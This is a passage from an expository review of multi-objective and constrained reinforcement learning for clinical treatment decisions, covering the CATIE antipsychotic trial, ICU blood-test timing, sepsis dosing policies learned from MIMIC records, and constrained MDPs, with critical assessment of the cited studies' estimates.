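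Patients' measurements are continuous, so the program estimates these averages by linear regression. At the last decision it needs two regressions, one for each reward, because the coefficients for any weighting are a weighted average of the two sets. At earlier decisions it repeats the regression at every kink. The result is exact for every weighting, including narrow ranges that testing only ten or twenty weightings could miss. The number of kinks can grow exponentially with the number of decisions, but this analysis had only two decisions.

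With three objectives, the weightings fill a triangle instead of a line. Each corner puts all the weight on one objective, and each drug is best over some region of the triangle.

### Reading the charts

For patients with middling symptoms, the two-objective charts gave these results:

| Patients | Best if only symptoms count | Best for intermediate weights | Best if only BMI counts |
|---|---|---|---|
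| Starting the trial | Olanzapine | Olanzapine or ziprasidone | Ziprasidone |
| First drug did not work | Clozapine | Clozapine for most weights | One of the other three drugs |
| First drug had intolerable side effects | Olanzapine | Risperidone | Ziprasidone |

The results for olanzapine and ziprasidone agree with earlier research on weight gain. Among patients who have stopped a first drug because of side effects, olanzapine suits those who care mainly about symptoms, and risperidone and then ziprasidone become better choices as avoiding weight gain matters more. A patient whose preferences fall near the boundary between two drugs can expect about the same weighted result from either, so the choice could depend on cost or dosing schedule.

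On the chart, $\delta$ sets the exchange rate between BMI and symptoms. At 0.5, one percentile of BMI is worth one percentile of symptoms, and at 0.75 it is worth three. Few patients think in these units, and the scale is easy to distort. If an analyst multiplied the BMI reward by 50, a boundary at 0.5 would move to about 0.02, and a patient who asked for an even balance would get the drug suited to someone who cared almost entirely about weight. Lizotte and colleagues warn about this and point out that rescaling doesn't change which drugs appear on the chart or their order.

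The boundaries also have no margins of error, and Lizotte and colleagues did not correct for missing data. They acknowledge both limitations, which an earlier analysis of the trial with a single reward had addressed. They had so few data on patients whose first drug had failed that they combined the three alternatives to clozapine into one option.

That group also shows the problem with leaving out an objective. Clozapine came out best for everyone except patients who strongly preferred to control their weight, yet Lizotte and colleagues describe it as a last resort that is much more toxic than the other drugs. None of the three rewards measures toxicity directly, so no point on the chart represents a patient who is especially worried about it.

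Leaving out an objective can also rule out a useful drug. Lizotte and colleagues call a drug globally dominated if it is not the best choice for any patient under any weighting, and suggest that hospitals could use this information to decide which drugs to make available. With symptoms and BMI as the objectives, perphenazine and quetiapine were globally dominated as first drugs. When quality of life was added, no first drug was globally dominated. A hospital relying on the two-objective analysis could have dropped two drugs that some patients would want.

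This definition of "dominated" also excludes more options than Pareto dominance does. Policy C counts as dominated under it, so a drug that disappears from these charts may be a reasonable compromise that is not optimal under any weighted sum.

### Keeping compromises and letting preferences change

The 2012 method assumes the patient has the same $\delta$ at both decisions. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, consider this unrealistic, because living with a drug's side effects may change how much a patient minds them. They also object that weighted sums can discard moderate options. In their example, two extreme treatments score (1, 9) and (9, 1), and a weighted sum never picks a third treatment, which scores (4.9, 4.9).

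Their replacement keeps the rewards separate. It stores a list of expected returns for each drug and removes a drug only if another does better on every objective. For each patient state, it returns a set of acceptable drugs instead of a single recommendation. The method extends the approach in *Set-valued dynamic treatment regimes for competing outcomes* (Laber, Lizotte and Ferguson, 2012), which could handle only two treatments at a time and at most two decisions.

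The last decision is straightforward, but earlier ones are harder because the return from a first drug depends on which of the acceptable drugs the patient takes next. The program therefore has to calculate a separate vector return for each rule that doctors and patients might follow later. If 100 patients each had two acceptable second drugs, there would be $2^{100}$ ways to assign them.

Lizotte and Laber reduce this number by considering only rules that a regression on the patients' measurements could produce. This allows a rule such as "risperidone below a certain symptom score and olanzapine above it" but excludes rules that switch back and forth between nearly identical patients. The number of rules then grows as a power of the number of patients, not exponentially. A first drug stays in the set if, under at least one later rule, no alternative dominates it. A stricter version would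 require this under every later rule, which protects against poor later choices but can leave the set empty.

The doctor sees the expected result on each objective and chooses again at every visit, so the choice can change if a patient starts to mind weight gain more. C also stays available. On the CATIE data, Lizotte and Laber report that the method offered more choice than the earlier method. The computation still grows exponentially with the number of patient features and the number of decisions, and they present the analysis as a proof of concept.

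Pareto dominance has two faults as a rule for discarding treatments. It removes a drug that is only trivially worse than another, although a doctor might want it for a patient who is allergic to the better one. It also keeps a drug that is slightly better on one objective and much worse on another. Lizotte and Laber therefore ask clinicians for a threshold $\Delta_d$ on each objective, below which a difference has no practical importance.

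Their first rule using these thresholds removes a drug if it is not importantly better on any objective and is importantly worse on at least one. This deals with both faults but behaves oddly. With thresholds of 0.5, a drug scoring (4.9, 4.9) removes one scoring (3, 5.2), which in turn removes one scoring (1.8, 5.6). The first drug doesn't remove the third directly, because 5.6 is importantly better than 4.9. Adding the middle drug to the comparison would therefore shorten the list of acceptable drugs. To avoid this, they adopt a stronger requirement, under which drug $a_1$ removes drug $a_2$ only if

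$$Q_d(a_2) \le Q_d(a_1) \ \text{for every } d \quad \text{and} \quad Q_d(a_2) < Q_d(a_1) - \Delta_d \ \text{for some } d$$

This keeps near-equals but no longer removes drugs that are slightly better on one objective and much worse on another.

Keeping near-equal treatments also partly protects against leaving out an objective. Suppose the hospital had listed only survival, with a threshold of 5 percentage points. A and C would stay on the list because they are only 4 and 3 points behind B, and a doctor who knew about the harm could still choose A. With a threshold of 2 points, the analysis would remove both. The protection works only if a safer treatment does almost as well on the listed objectives and the doctor knows about the harm that the analysis left out.

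Listing more objectives reduces the risk of omitting one but makes the sets of remaining treatments larger. If two drugs rank independently on each objective, the chance that one dominates the other is one in two with two objectives and one in sixteen with five. Lizotte and Laber see the extra choice as a benefit and want to eliminate only clearly inferior treatments. The sets also grow more slowly when objectives are correlated. In the 2012 charts, once the weight on BMI was fixed, the best drug usually did not depend on how the remaining weight was divided between symptoms and quality of life. The researchers suspect this is because patients with fewer symptoms tend to have a better quality of life.

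### When to order a blood test

A psychiatrist can discuss several drugs with a patient at a monthly visit, but decisions in intensive care come too often for that. *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt, 2018) adapts the 2016 method to decide whether to order a blood test in each hour of a patient's stay. Too few tests can delay treatment, while too many cost money, produce false alarms and contribute to anaemia.

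They used 6,060 admissions lasting one to twenty days from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, with 3,636 for training and 2,424 for testing. They studied white blood cell count, lactate, creatinine and blood urea nitrogen (the last two reflect kidney function). Because doctors measure these only a few times a day, they used a statistical model to estimate hourly values and their uncertainty.

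The reward had four components, all of them zero if the policy ordered no test:

| Component | Reward for ordering a test |
|---|---|
| Organ failure | 1 if the estimated SOFA score had risen by at least 2 since the previous hour |
| Treatment | 1 for each type of treatment, such as antibiotics or dialysis, given in the next hour |
| Information | The gap between the forecast and the last measured value, beyond a minimum |
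| Cost | $-e^{-h/6}$, where $h$ is the number of hours since the last such test |

The penalty for repeating a test is 0.85 after one hour, 0.37 after six hours and only 0.02 after a day. The treatment component is a doubtful proxy because it rests on the assumption that a test shortly before a treatment helped bring it about, although the doctor may already have decided to treat.

The program learned an expected return for each component separately. In each round, it removed any action that did worse than another on all four. It then applied a filter like the one in the 2016 method, keeping only choices that its decision-tree model could represent. This stricter pruning made it possible to go from two decisions to stays of 24 hours or more. It often left both options, test and no test, so Cheng and colleagues added a rule to choose between them. The policy orders a test only if

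$$Q_d(s, \text{no test}) < Q_d(s, \text{test}) + \varepsilon_d \quad \text{for every objective } d$$

The slack $\varepsilon_d$ allows a test to be somewhat worse on an objective. The slack on cost effectively determines how often the policy orders tests. Every test has a cost and raises the cost of the next one by resetting the time since the last test, so without slack the policy would almost never order one. Cheng and colleagues set the slack so that the policy recommended roughly as many tests as doctors had ordered in the training records. Although they kept the four objectives separate throughout learning, they settled the trade-off by copying the testing rate of doctors who, by the researchers' own account, order too many tests.

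Cheng and colleagues nevertheless report large reductions on the test records. The policy recommended 12,358 white blood cell counts, 44% fewer than the 22,172 that doctors actually ordered, and 27% fewer lactate tests. Much of this reduction may come from how the recommendations were counted. When the policy recommended a test for several hours in a row and the doctors ordered none in between, the researchers counted only the first recommendation. They argue, reasonably, that the later ones assume nobody acted on the first. But after a real test the policy might have recommended another a few hours later, and the records cannot show how often.

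Weighted importance sampling estimated that the policy did better than the doctors on all four reward components for all four tests. Cheng and colleagues used a version that weights each reward only by the decisions before it, which makes the estimate less variable. Even so, stays lasted 24 to 480 hourly decisions, so few patients received care that matched the policy for long. The policy's advantage over rules that ordered tests at random was less convincing. It did better on at least two of the three components other than cost for every test except lactate, and they suggest that sparse lactate orders made those estimates noisy. A random rule that tests very often also has an advantage on these three components, since only ordered tests can earn reward on them.

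The recommended tests appeared about twice as informative as the doctors' tests, with an average information gain of 1.53 against 0.69 for white blood cell count and 0.38 against 0.19 for lactate. However, nobody drew blood at the recommended times, so the statistical model supplied the "true" values, and the policy was trained to increase a similar quantity calculated by the same model.

The policy also recommended tests earlier than doctors ordered them. For white blood cell counts, the earliest test in the 48 hours before a major treatment came an average of 13.2 hours before the treatment started, compared with 9.1 hours for the doctors' tests. Cheng and colleagues infer that treatment might start sooner. That is possible, but a rule that ordered a test every hour would get the best score on this measure, and the study does not show that any doctor would have acted on the earlier result.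 Their case for trying the system with clinicians in charge is stronger, because an unnecessary blood test does much less damage than a wrong dose of vasopressor.

### Who sets the trade-off

In both the trial and the laboratory study, somebody still has to choose. Lizotte and colleagues accept this, but argue that their charts make better use of patients' and doctors' time, which goes to the evidence about treatments instead of a questionnaire about preferences. *Estimation and optimization of composite outcomes* argues against having experts choose in advance, because a single expert-made score for all patients ignores differences in what they want, and experts sometimes can't produce a good one.

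Some methods require less from experts. Duke, Laber and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal treatment strategies for prioritized outcomes*, address cases where experts can rank outcomes by importance but cannot combine them into a meaningful number. Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, need only a plausible range of weights, which they think a specialist can often supply. They then learn a model of how patients respond to treatment that is meant to produce good policies across that range. A hospital could use the model to plan aggressive cancer treatment for one patient and palliative care for another, or to plan again when a patient's priorities change.

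This is a good answer to unstable preferences, as long as they stay within the range. But Sharma and colleagues still combine a fixed list of rewards in a weighted sum, so no weight would select policy C, and their method can't account for a harm that nobody listed. Policies that take the weights as an input have the same limits if they also rank treatments by a weighted sum.

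## Learning from intensive care records with several rewards

Sepsis treatments in intensive-care records were not randomly assigned, unlike the treatments in the antipsychotic trial, and a wrong dose can do far more harm than an unnecessary blood test. Researchers have still used multiple rewards with such records, by training a single policy that accepts any weighting of them, using the less reliable ones only to rule treatments out, or requiring a new policy to match current practice on every reward.

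### One policy for any weighting

A hospital that trains a policy with a weight of 0.7 on survival and 0.3 on short stays has to train a new one if it later prefers an even split. Bansal and Sharma (2025), in *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, tried to avoid this retraining by giving the policy the weights as an input, along with the patient's state. Using MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the MIMIC-III records, they compared three such policies with three that had fixed, equal weights.

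Two of the flexible policies adapt conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that lowers the estimated value of treatments missing from the records. One appends the weights to the patient's data, and the other uses a gate to control their influence. The third, PEDA DT, is a decision transformer, a network that learns to predict the next treatment from earlier states, earlier treatments and the return that followed. In clinical use, the user specifies a high return and the network proposes treatments that tended to precede high returns.

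Conditioning a decision transformer on a good outcome doesn't remove the bias in hospital records. In the earlier example of 200 patients with identical charts, the dose made no difference, but doctors gave the high dose mainly to the sicker patients. Half of all patients received the high dose, compared with 41% of survivors (58 of 140). A decision transformer conditioned on survival would therefore favour the low dose.

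The fixed-weight policies were ordinary CQL, DDQN (a standard neural-network form of Q-learning) and behaviour cloning, which imitates the doctors. The table gives some of the estimated returns, with confidence interval widths in brackets for weighted importance sampling. The intervals for fitted Q evaluation were never wider than 0.003.

| Weight on survival | PEDA DT, importance sampling | CQL, importance sampling | PEDA DT, fitted Q | DDQN, fitted Q |
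|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 (0.015) | 0.883 (0.022) | 0.588 | 0.567 |
| 0.4 | 0.560 (0.307) | 0.883 (0.017) | 0.608 | 0.570 |
| 0.5 | 0.881 (0.270) | 0.883 (0.006) | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 | 0.912 (0.269) | 0.883 (0.005) | 0.572 | 0.571 |
| 1 | 0.913 (0.621) | 0.883 (0.005) | 0.529 | 0.574 |

Bansal and Sharma conclude that PEDA DT is more flexible than the fixed policies and keeps high returns across the weightings. With all the weight on survival, PEDA DT scores 0.913 under importance sampling, compared with 0.883 for CQL. But its interval is 0.621 wide, so it extends below 0.38 if returns cannot exceed 1. Under fitted Q evaluation with the same weighting, PEDA DT scores 0.529, below DDQN's 0.574, even though DDQN was trained with half its weight on short stays. PEDA DT also does no better there than behaviour cloning, which imitates the doctors and scores 0.529.

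The tables also can't show whether the policy responded to the weights as intended. Each entry is a single weighted total, but a test of flexibility needs a separate estimate for each objective, to check that survival improves as its weight rises. A fixed policy's weighted score changes linearly with the weights and stays constant only if its two returns are equal. Bansal and Sharma instead treat the constant scores of fixed policies as a sign of rigidity. Behaviour cloning shows the expected pattern under importance sampling, falling steadily from 0.904 to 0.045. CQL stays at 0.883 and DDQN at 0.664 for all eleven weightings, although under fitted Q evaluation CQL falls from 0.590 to 0.502. The paper does not explain this, but the importance-sampling calculation may have kept the equal weights throughout for these two policies.

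The same straight-line rule can be used to test PEDA DT. Its policy for equal weights scored 0.881, and its policy for a weight of 0.6 scored 0.912. If the equal-weights policy would score more than 0.912 at 0.6, it beats the policy meant for that weight. If not, it must score at least 0.850 at 0.4, where the policy meant for that weight scored only 0.560. Either way, a user at one of these two weights could have done better by entering equal weights instead. Noise could explain this, but it could equally explain the high scores.

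Even a policy that worked as intended would address only wrong weights, not omitted harms or poor proxies. It would also need records that cover many trade-offs. In robotics, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a similar policy on recorded movements, each labelled with a preference, in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They still describe coverage as a problem, since 100 points along each of $n$ objectives would require $100^n$ samples. Hospital records have no such labels, and they contain few examples of treatment that disregards survival.

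Other recent clinical work keeps the weights fixed. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) compares a policy trained to reduce pain alone with one also trained to reduce deaths up to 30 days after discharge. The second policy's reward includes a harm that the first leaves out. However, the researchers chose the weighting, ten to one in favour of avoiding death, while tuning the model's other settings, although it is a judgement about how much pain a patient should bear for a better chance of living.

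### Length of stay as an objective

A reward for short stays in intensive care encourages early discharge and, worse, also rewards quick deaths. *Statistical analysis of a cluster-randomized clinical trial on adult general intensive care*, the analysis plan for a Brazilian trial of remote critical care, describes length of stay as a composite of the time to leaving alive and the time to death.

Suppose survival earns 1 and death 0, while the length-of-stay reward starts at 1 and loses 0.05 for each day. A patient who dies on day 2 earns 0 for survival and 0.9 for length of stay. A patient who recovers after 15 days earns 1 for survival and 0.25 for length of stay. If the two weights sum to 1, the death scores higher than the recovery once the weight on length of stay exceeds about 0.61. Bansal and Sharma tested weights above that but do not define their length-of-stay reward, so it is unclear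 whether theirs has this fault.

*How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* compares two obvious ways to account for deaths, using data on patients with pneumonia. Counting only survivors gave quite different results from assigning the longest stay to everyone who died, even on the same data. The paper recommends treating death as a competing risk, so that analysts estimate the chances of discharge and death together. Counting only survivors would be especially misleading for a treatment policy, because the policy affects who survives.

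Another option, which *Prioritizing attributes of approaches to analyzing patient-centered outcomes that are truncated* lists among several, is a composite outcome that includes death. A hospital could, for example, reward days spent alive and at home during the first month, so that an early death would earn nothing. But anyone setting the weights would need to know that death would count under both objectives, so a weight of 0.5 on survival would give survival more than half of the influence.

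### Ruling out treatments before choosing

SOFA scores and lactate levels give a program faster feedback than 90-day survival, but adding them to the reward can change which policy is best. In *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023) use these measurements mainly to rule out treatments. They reason that a measurement too imprecise to identify the best treatment may still identify bad ones.

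In the first stage, the program learns a vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a)$ containing one expected return for each reward, including survival. The value of a treatment now depends on what the patient receives later, and the best later treatment depends on the weights. For each update, the program therefore draws a plausible weighting $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ and assumes that later treatment will suit it:

$$\mathbf{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{r} + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi^{\beta}(a' \mid s';\, \hat{\mathbf{w}}^{\top}\mathbf{Q})\; \mathbf{Q}(s',a')$$

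The policy $\pi^\beta$ gives more probability to treatments with a higher weighted value, and a larger $\beta$ strengthens this preference. For any other weighting, the treatment assumed for later steps may not be the best, so the estimate tends to be too low.

The program then draws many weightings for each patient state, at least three times as many as there are treatments. It picks one treatment under each weighting and keeps every treatment it has picked at least once. A treatment that does poorly under every weighting rarely makes this shortlist $\Pi(s)$. In the second stage, the program learns from survival alone but can choose only from the shortlist. In simplified form, the update is:

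$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r^{\text{survival}} + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Pi(s')} Q(s',a')$$

Shirali and colleagues first tested shortlisting in a sepsis simulator with three treatments, each either on or off. To imitate missing outcomes, they hid the final result in 90% of the simulated courses. Shortlisting gave better policies than learning from survival alone. Ordinary Q-learning with the indicators added to the reward could do about as well, but only if the indicators had the right weight. Raising that weight from 0.1 to 1 reduced the return from 2 to −8, on a scale from −100 to 100, which was worse than leaving the indicators out. Shortlisting stayed stable over a range of assumptions about the weights.

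It also performed well despite random noise in the indicators in a separate test with a simulated moon lander. This is only partly reassuring, because the errors of a poor proxy don't average out over many patients as random errors do. If a drug lowers lactate without helping the patient, more data will only make the program more likely to recommend it. A treatment removed in the first stage also can't return in the second, even if it would save lives.

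For the hospital test, Shirali and colleagues used 20,912 stays from MIMIC-III. They kept the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations and its reward of +100 if the patient survived 90 days and −100 if not. Four further rewards measured falls in SOFA score and lactate over four and eight hours. The comparison included batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which allows only treatments that doctors were reasonably likely to give.

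| Policy | Estimated value (± standard error) | Agreement with doctors | Average shortlist | Shortlist includes the doctor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 51.9 | | | |
| CQL, best setting | 35 ± 21 | 18.6% | | |
| BCQ, best setting | 51 ± 22 | 42.8% | | |
| Shortlist, β = 20 | 32 ± 12 | 11.3% | 19.7 | 94.7% |
| Shortlist, β = 40 | 41 ± 15 | 15.6% | 11.6 | 83.3% |
| Shortlist, β = 160 | 66 ± 19 | 22.1% | 4.1 | 49.4% |

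The policy's value of 66 corresponds to 83% survival, compared with 76% for the doctors. But the 14-point gap in value is smaller than the standard error, so the result does not show that the policy beats the doctors, or even the other algorithms. The policy also agreed with doctors on only 22% of decisions, so the importance-sampling estimate probably depends on very few patients. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate has high variance.

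They therefore added a second measure, which compares mortality in the quarter of recorded decisions with the lowest learned values and the quarter with the highest. The gap was about 25 percentage points for the shortlisting method, roughly the same for CQL and about 14 for BCQ. A large gap is encouraging but doesn't show that a method can choose the right dose, because a program that estimated only how ill each patient was would also produce one.

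The last column of the table is more worrying because it shows that the strictest shortlist, which produced the best estimated value, excluded the doctor's actual choice about half the time. Shirali and colleagues point out that its 49% inclusion rate is well above the 16% expected from picking four of the 25 options at random. However, doctors in the AI Clinician study gave vasopressors in just 17% of cases. If these doctors behaved similarly, a rule that kept only the five options without a vasopressor would include about 83% of their choices. Excluding half of the doctors' decisions isn't necessarily wrong, but survival data are never used to check whether it is.

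This method suits outcomes that come too late or too rarely to learn from, and it gives poor proxies less influence than a combined reward would. It does not address harms that none of the rewards measures. More recent work on sepsis has focused on comparing rewards more cleanly. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) trains policies on different rewards, including survival alone and a SOFA-based reward, with the same algorithm and settings, so differences between the policies should come from the reward. The researchers still have to judge the policies from records.

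### Improving on every objective at once

Instead of deciding which rewards to trust, a hospital could require a new policy to do at least as well as its doctors on all of them. Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, let the user choose weights but accept only policies that meet this condition:

$$P\big(J_k^{\pi} - J_k^{\pi_b} > -\zeta \ \text{ for every objective } k \,\big|\, \mathcal{D}\big) > 1 - \delta$$

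$J_k^\pi$ is the expected return of the new policy on objective $k$, $J_k^{\pi_b}$ is that of the doctors' policy, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of records. The user sets the tolerated loss $\zeta$ and the accepted risk of error $\delta$.

The condition has to apply to each objective separately, because a large gain on one can hide a loss on another in the weighted total. Suppose doctors currently follow policy A from the invented sepsis example, with 80% survival and 10% serious harm, and the weight on harm is 0.1. Policy B, with 84% survival and 30% serious harm, scores 0.81 against 0.79 for A, so it would pass a test on the total despite tripling the number of patients seriously harmed. Testing each objective separately would reject B because it does worse than A on harm.

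If no loss were allowed, the method would also reject policy C, and if doctors currently followed B or C, it would reject the other two, since none of the three policies dominates another. The method can therefore find improvements that worsen none of the listed objectives, but it cannot help a hospital that wants a different trade-off.

The algorithm improves the policy one patient state at a time. It maximises the weighted value of the treatments, subject to two constraints:

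$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a \mid s) - \pi_b(a \mid s)\big| \le \epsilon$$

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\big[Q_k^{\pi_b}(s,a) - V_k^{\pi_b}(s)\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } k$$

The first constraint limits departures from the doctors' policy. The error term $e(s,a)$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of times doctors gave treatment $a$ in state $s$, so changing the probability of a treatment seen 10 times uses ten times as much of the budget $\epsilon$ as the same change for one seen 1,000 times. The second constraint requires the new choice of treatments to look at least as good as the doctors' on each objective.

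Satija and colleagues derive a guarantee from this. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy satisfies

$$V_k^{\pi}(s) - V_k^{\pi_b}(s) \ge -\frac{\epsilon\, V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

for every objective and state, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. With rewards of ±100 for survival and $\gamma = 0.99$, the possible loss is $10{,}000\,\epsilon$ points. Limiting it to 2 points, or one percentage point of survival, requires $\epsilon = 0.0002$. Suppose doctors gave each treatment 1,000 times in some state. With 752 states, 25 treatments, $\delta = 0.1$ and the usual formula for the error in estimated returns, $e(s,a)$ is about 0.16. The new policy could then change the treatment of roughly 6 in every 10,000 patients in that state. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes treatment never ends, but allowing for only 18 decisions raises the figure to fewer than 40.

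This agrees with *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022), which found that useful bounds required huge amounts of data. It also showed that the single-objective algorithms behind this method are not provably safe, contrary to the claims in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019). One proof assumed that uncertainty about a patient's next state could not greatly exceed uncertainty about the present one, which is false when patients from a common state spread out into many rare ones. Satija and colleagues avoid that assumption by adding the second constraint, but they calculate it from a model fitted to the records. The corrected proof by Scholl and colleagues uses averages of observed returns instead, because they know of no way to justify this step for a fitted model. The guarantee therefore seems to have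 a theoretical gap, apart from any problems with using it in a hospital.

The method did well in simulations, where its assumptions held. In 100 random grid worlds, a program had to reach a goal quickly while avoiding pits. Optimising the weighted total often made the program worse than its starting policy on at least one objective, however much data it had. With suitable settings, the method kept such failures below the 10% limit even with few records. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* reports that beyond 17 objectives, the method tended to return the starting policy unchanged.

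For the sepsis test, Satija and colleagues used records of 20,954 patients and the AI Clinician's states and doses. The first objective was survival, and the second was a penalty of 10 points for any treatment that doctors had given fewer than ten times in the patient's state. The penalty encourages caution where data are sparse, but it isn't a patient outcome. They estimated the returns with a doubly robust method, which combines importance weights with a fitted value function.

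| Policy | Weights on survival and rare treatments | Survival return | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | | 64.78 | 13.58 |
| Weighted total only | 1 and 0 | 97.68 | 27.64 |
| With both constraints | 1 and 0 | 66.11 | 13.42 |
| Weighted total only | 1 and 1 | 87.17 | 2.41 |
| With both constraints | 1 and 1 | 86.77 | 2.53 |

When the user cared only about survival, the constrained policy stayed close to the doctors' practice and gained 1.33 points, equivalent to less than one percentage point of survival. The unconstrained policy had a far higher estimated return but used rare treatments twice as much as the doctors did.

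Equal weights gave a much larger estimated gain, but the safety method probably contributed little to it. Optimizing the weighted total alone did slightly better and met the same condition. A version without the budget $\epsilon$ produced exactly the same results as the full method, so the budget, on which the guarantee depends, had apparently become too loose to restrict anything. The estimate is also as hard to believe as the AI Clinician's, since a return of 86.77 implies almost no deaths in a group where 13.8% died. Satija and colleagues say their results don't mean the policies are ready for intensive care.

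Penalising rare treatments made the recommendations look more like normal practice. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 722 of the 750 patient groups. The policy trained on survival alone recommended a vasopressor in 562 of those 722 groups, while the constrained policy with equal weights did so in 93.

The constraints are most useful when the weights are badly chosen. In an extreme test, Satija and colleagues set both weights to zero, so the unconstrained program's reward did not favor any treatment. Its estimated survival return was −89.39, compared with 67.73 for the constrained policy. The constraints do not protect against a harm missing from the list of objectives, except to the extent that the policy stays close to what doctors already do.

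The guarantee also assumes that all the records come from one known policy, but hospital records come from many doctors, whose policies analysts must estimate. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) extends the approach to estimated policies. Unrecorded reasons for treatment are a harder problem, because the error term reflects only the amount of data. Among the 200 patients with identical charts, the high dose only looked more dangerous. More such records would shrink the error term and let the method move more patients to the low dose. If the high dose in fact saved a few lives, the new policy would withhold it, and the guarantee would still class that policy as safe with high probability.

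## Sepsis treatment under limits on oxygen saturation and urine output

A hospital that compares every new policy with its own doctors accepts whatever harm the doctors already cause. It can instead state how much harm it will tolerate and look for the best survival within that limit. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) puts this request into mathematics. It adds one or more costs $c_j(s,a)$ to the usual states, actions and rewards, sets a limit $d_j$ on each, and seeks the policy that solves

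$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_j}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_j(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_j \ \text{ for every } j$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected return, as before. Suppose each four-hour step with low blood oxygen adds a cost of 1, and costs are not discounted. Then $J_c$ is the expected number of such steps per patient, and a limit of 2 allows an average of two.

### Finding the penalty from the limit

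The usual way to solve this problem is to move the limits into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J(\pi) - \sum_j \lambda_j\big(J_{c_j}(\pi) - d_j\big), \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0$$

For fixed multipliers $\lambda_j$, the policy with the highest $L$ is the one that is best for the ordinary reward $r - \sum_j \lambda_j c_j$. Each multiplier is therefore a penalty weight, like the 30 points that Festor and colleagues chose by trial and error. The difference is that the designers now choose the limit, and the algorithm finds the weight by repeating two steps. It computes the best policy for the current multiplier, then adjusts the multiplier:

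$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_j + \alpha\,(J_{c_j}(\pi) - d_j)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while the policy violates the limit and falls while the policy is strictly within it. The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast the multiplier changes. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, interpret the multiplier as the penalty for violating the limit.

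This example uses the same three invented sepsis policies, with a limit of 20% on the probability of serious harm. Policy A has 80% survival and 10% harm, B has 84% and 30%, and C has 81% and 19%. B exceeds the limit, so C is the best single policy. But a hospital that assigned each patient to A or B by a fair coin toss would have 82% survival and exactly 20% harm.

The algorithm returns the coin toss between A and B instead of C. Starting from $\lambda = 0$ with $\alpha = 0.6$, B scores highest and exceeds the limit by 0.10, so the multiplier $\lambda$ rises by 0.06 a round. B still scores highest at 0.18, but A does at 0.24. A is below the limit, so the multiplier drops back to 0.18 and B scores highest again. The two then alternate, and the average output over many rounds is half A and half B. Stopping at the last round would give a hospital either A or B alone, and B harms 30% of patients.

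The multiplier that balances the two is 0.2, which can be checked by writing out $L$ for each policy:

| Policy | $L$ with a harm limit of 0.20 | Value at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 + 0.10λ | 0.820 |
| B | 0.84 − 0.10λ | 0.820 |
| C | 0.81 + 0.01λ | 0.812 |

The highest of the three values reaches its minimum only at λ = 0.2, where it is 0.82, the same as the survival rate of the coin toss. For the hospital, this multiplier means that raising the harm limit by one percentage point would raise survival by 0.2 points, or one extra survivor for every five extra patients harmed. It is equivalent to the 40-point penalty at which A overtook B.

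But the multiplier can't replace the limit. It is 0.2 for every harm limit between 0.10 and 0.30, and only the proportions of A and B change with the limit. A and B tie at a penalty of 0.2, so a hospital that kept that penalty and discarded the limit could give everybody B.

For small problems with known transition probabilities, a linear programme gives the answer directly. Its unknowns are the expected discounted numbers of times $x(s,a)$ that patients are in state $s$ and receive treatment $a$:

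$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, c_j(s,a) \le d_j$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} p(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a') \ \text{ for every } s$$

The second line requires the number of patients in each state to match the number who start there, with probability $\rho(s)$, or arrive from elsewhere. The share of $x(s,a)$ within a state is the probability of giving treatment $a$ there. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Eitan Altman's 1999 work with showing that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy of this kind, which may have to randomise. A linear programme has an optimal solution with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints. Every state that patients reach needs at least one non-zero unknown, so the policy has to randomise in at most as many states as there are cost limits. With 750 patient states and two limits, at least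 748 states would have a fixed treatment.

### Is it acceptable to toss a coin?

The argument for the coin toss is that it gives everyone the same chances beforehand, including a better chance of survival than C offers. Out of every thousand patients, ten more survive than under C, and ten more suffer serious harm. More patients would therefore die if the hospital rejected the coin toss, at least in an example where it knows all the probabilities.

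Clinical trials also assign treatments at random, but usually because doctors don't know which treatment is better, whereas this hospital knows the results of both. Its random assignment gives half of the patients a treatment with a 30% risk of serious harm, which the hospital would refuse to adopt for everyone. Lotteries are a familiar way to share something scarce, such as a drug in short supply. Here the scarce resource is permission to cause harm, and the hospital made it scarce by setting the limit.

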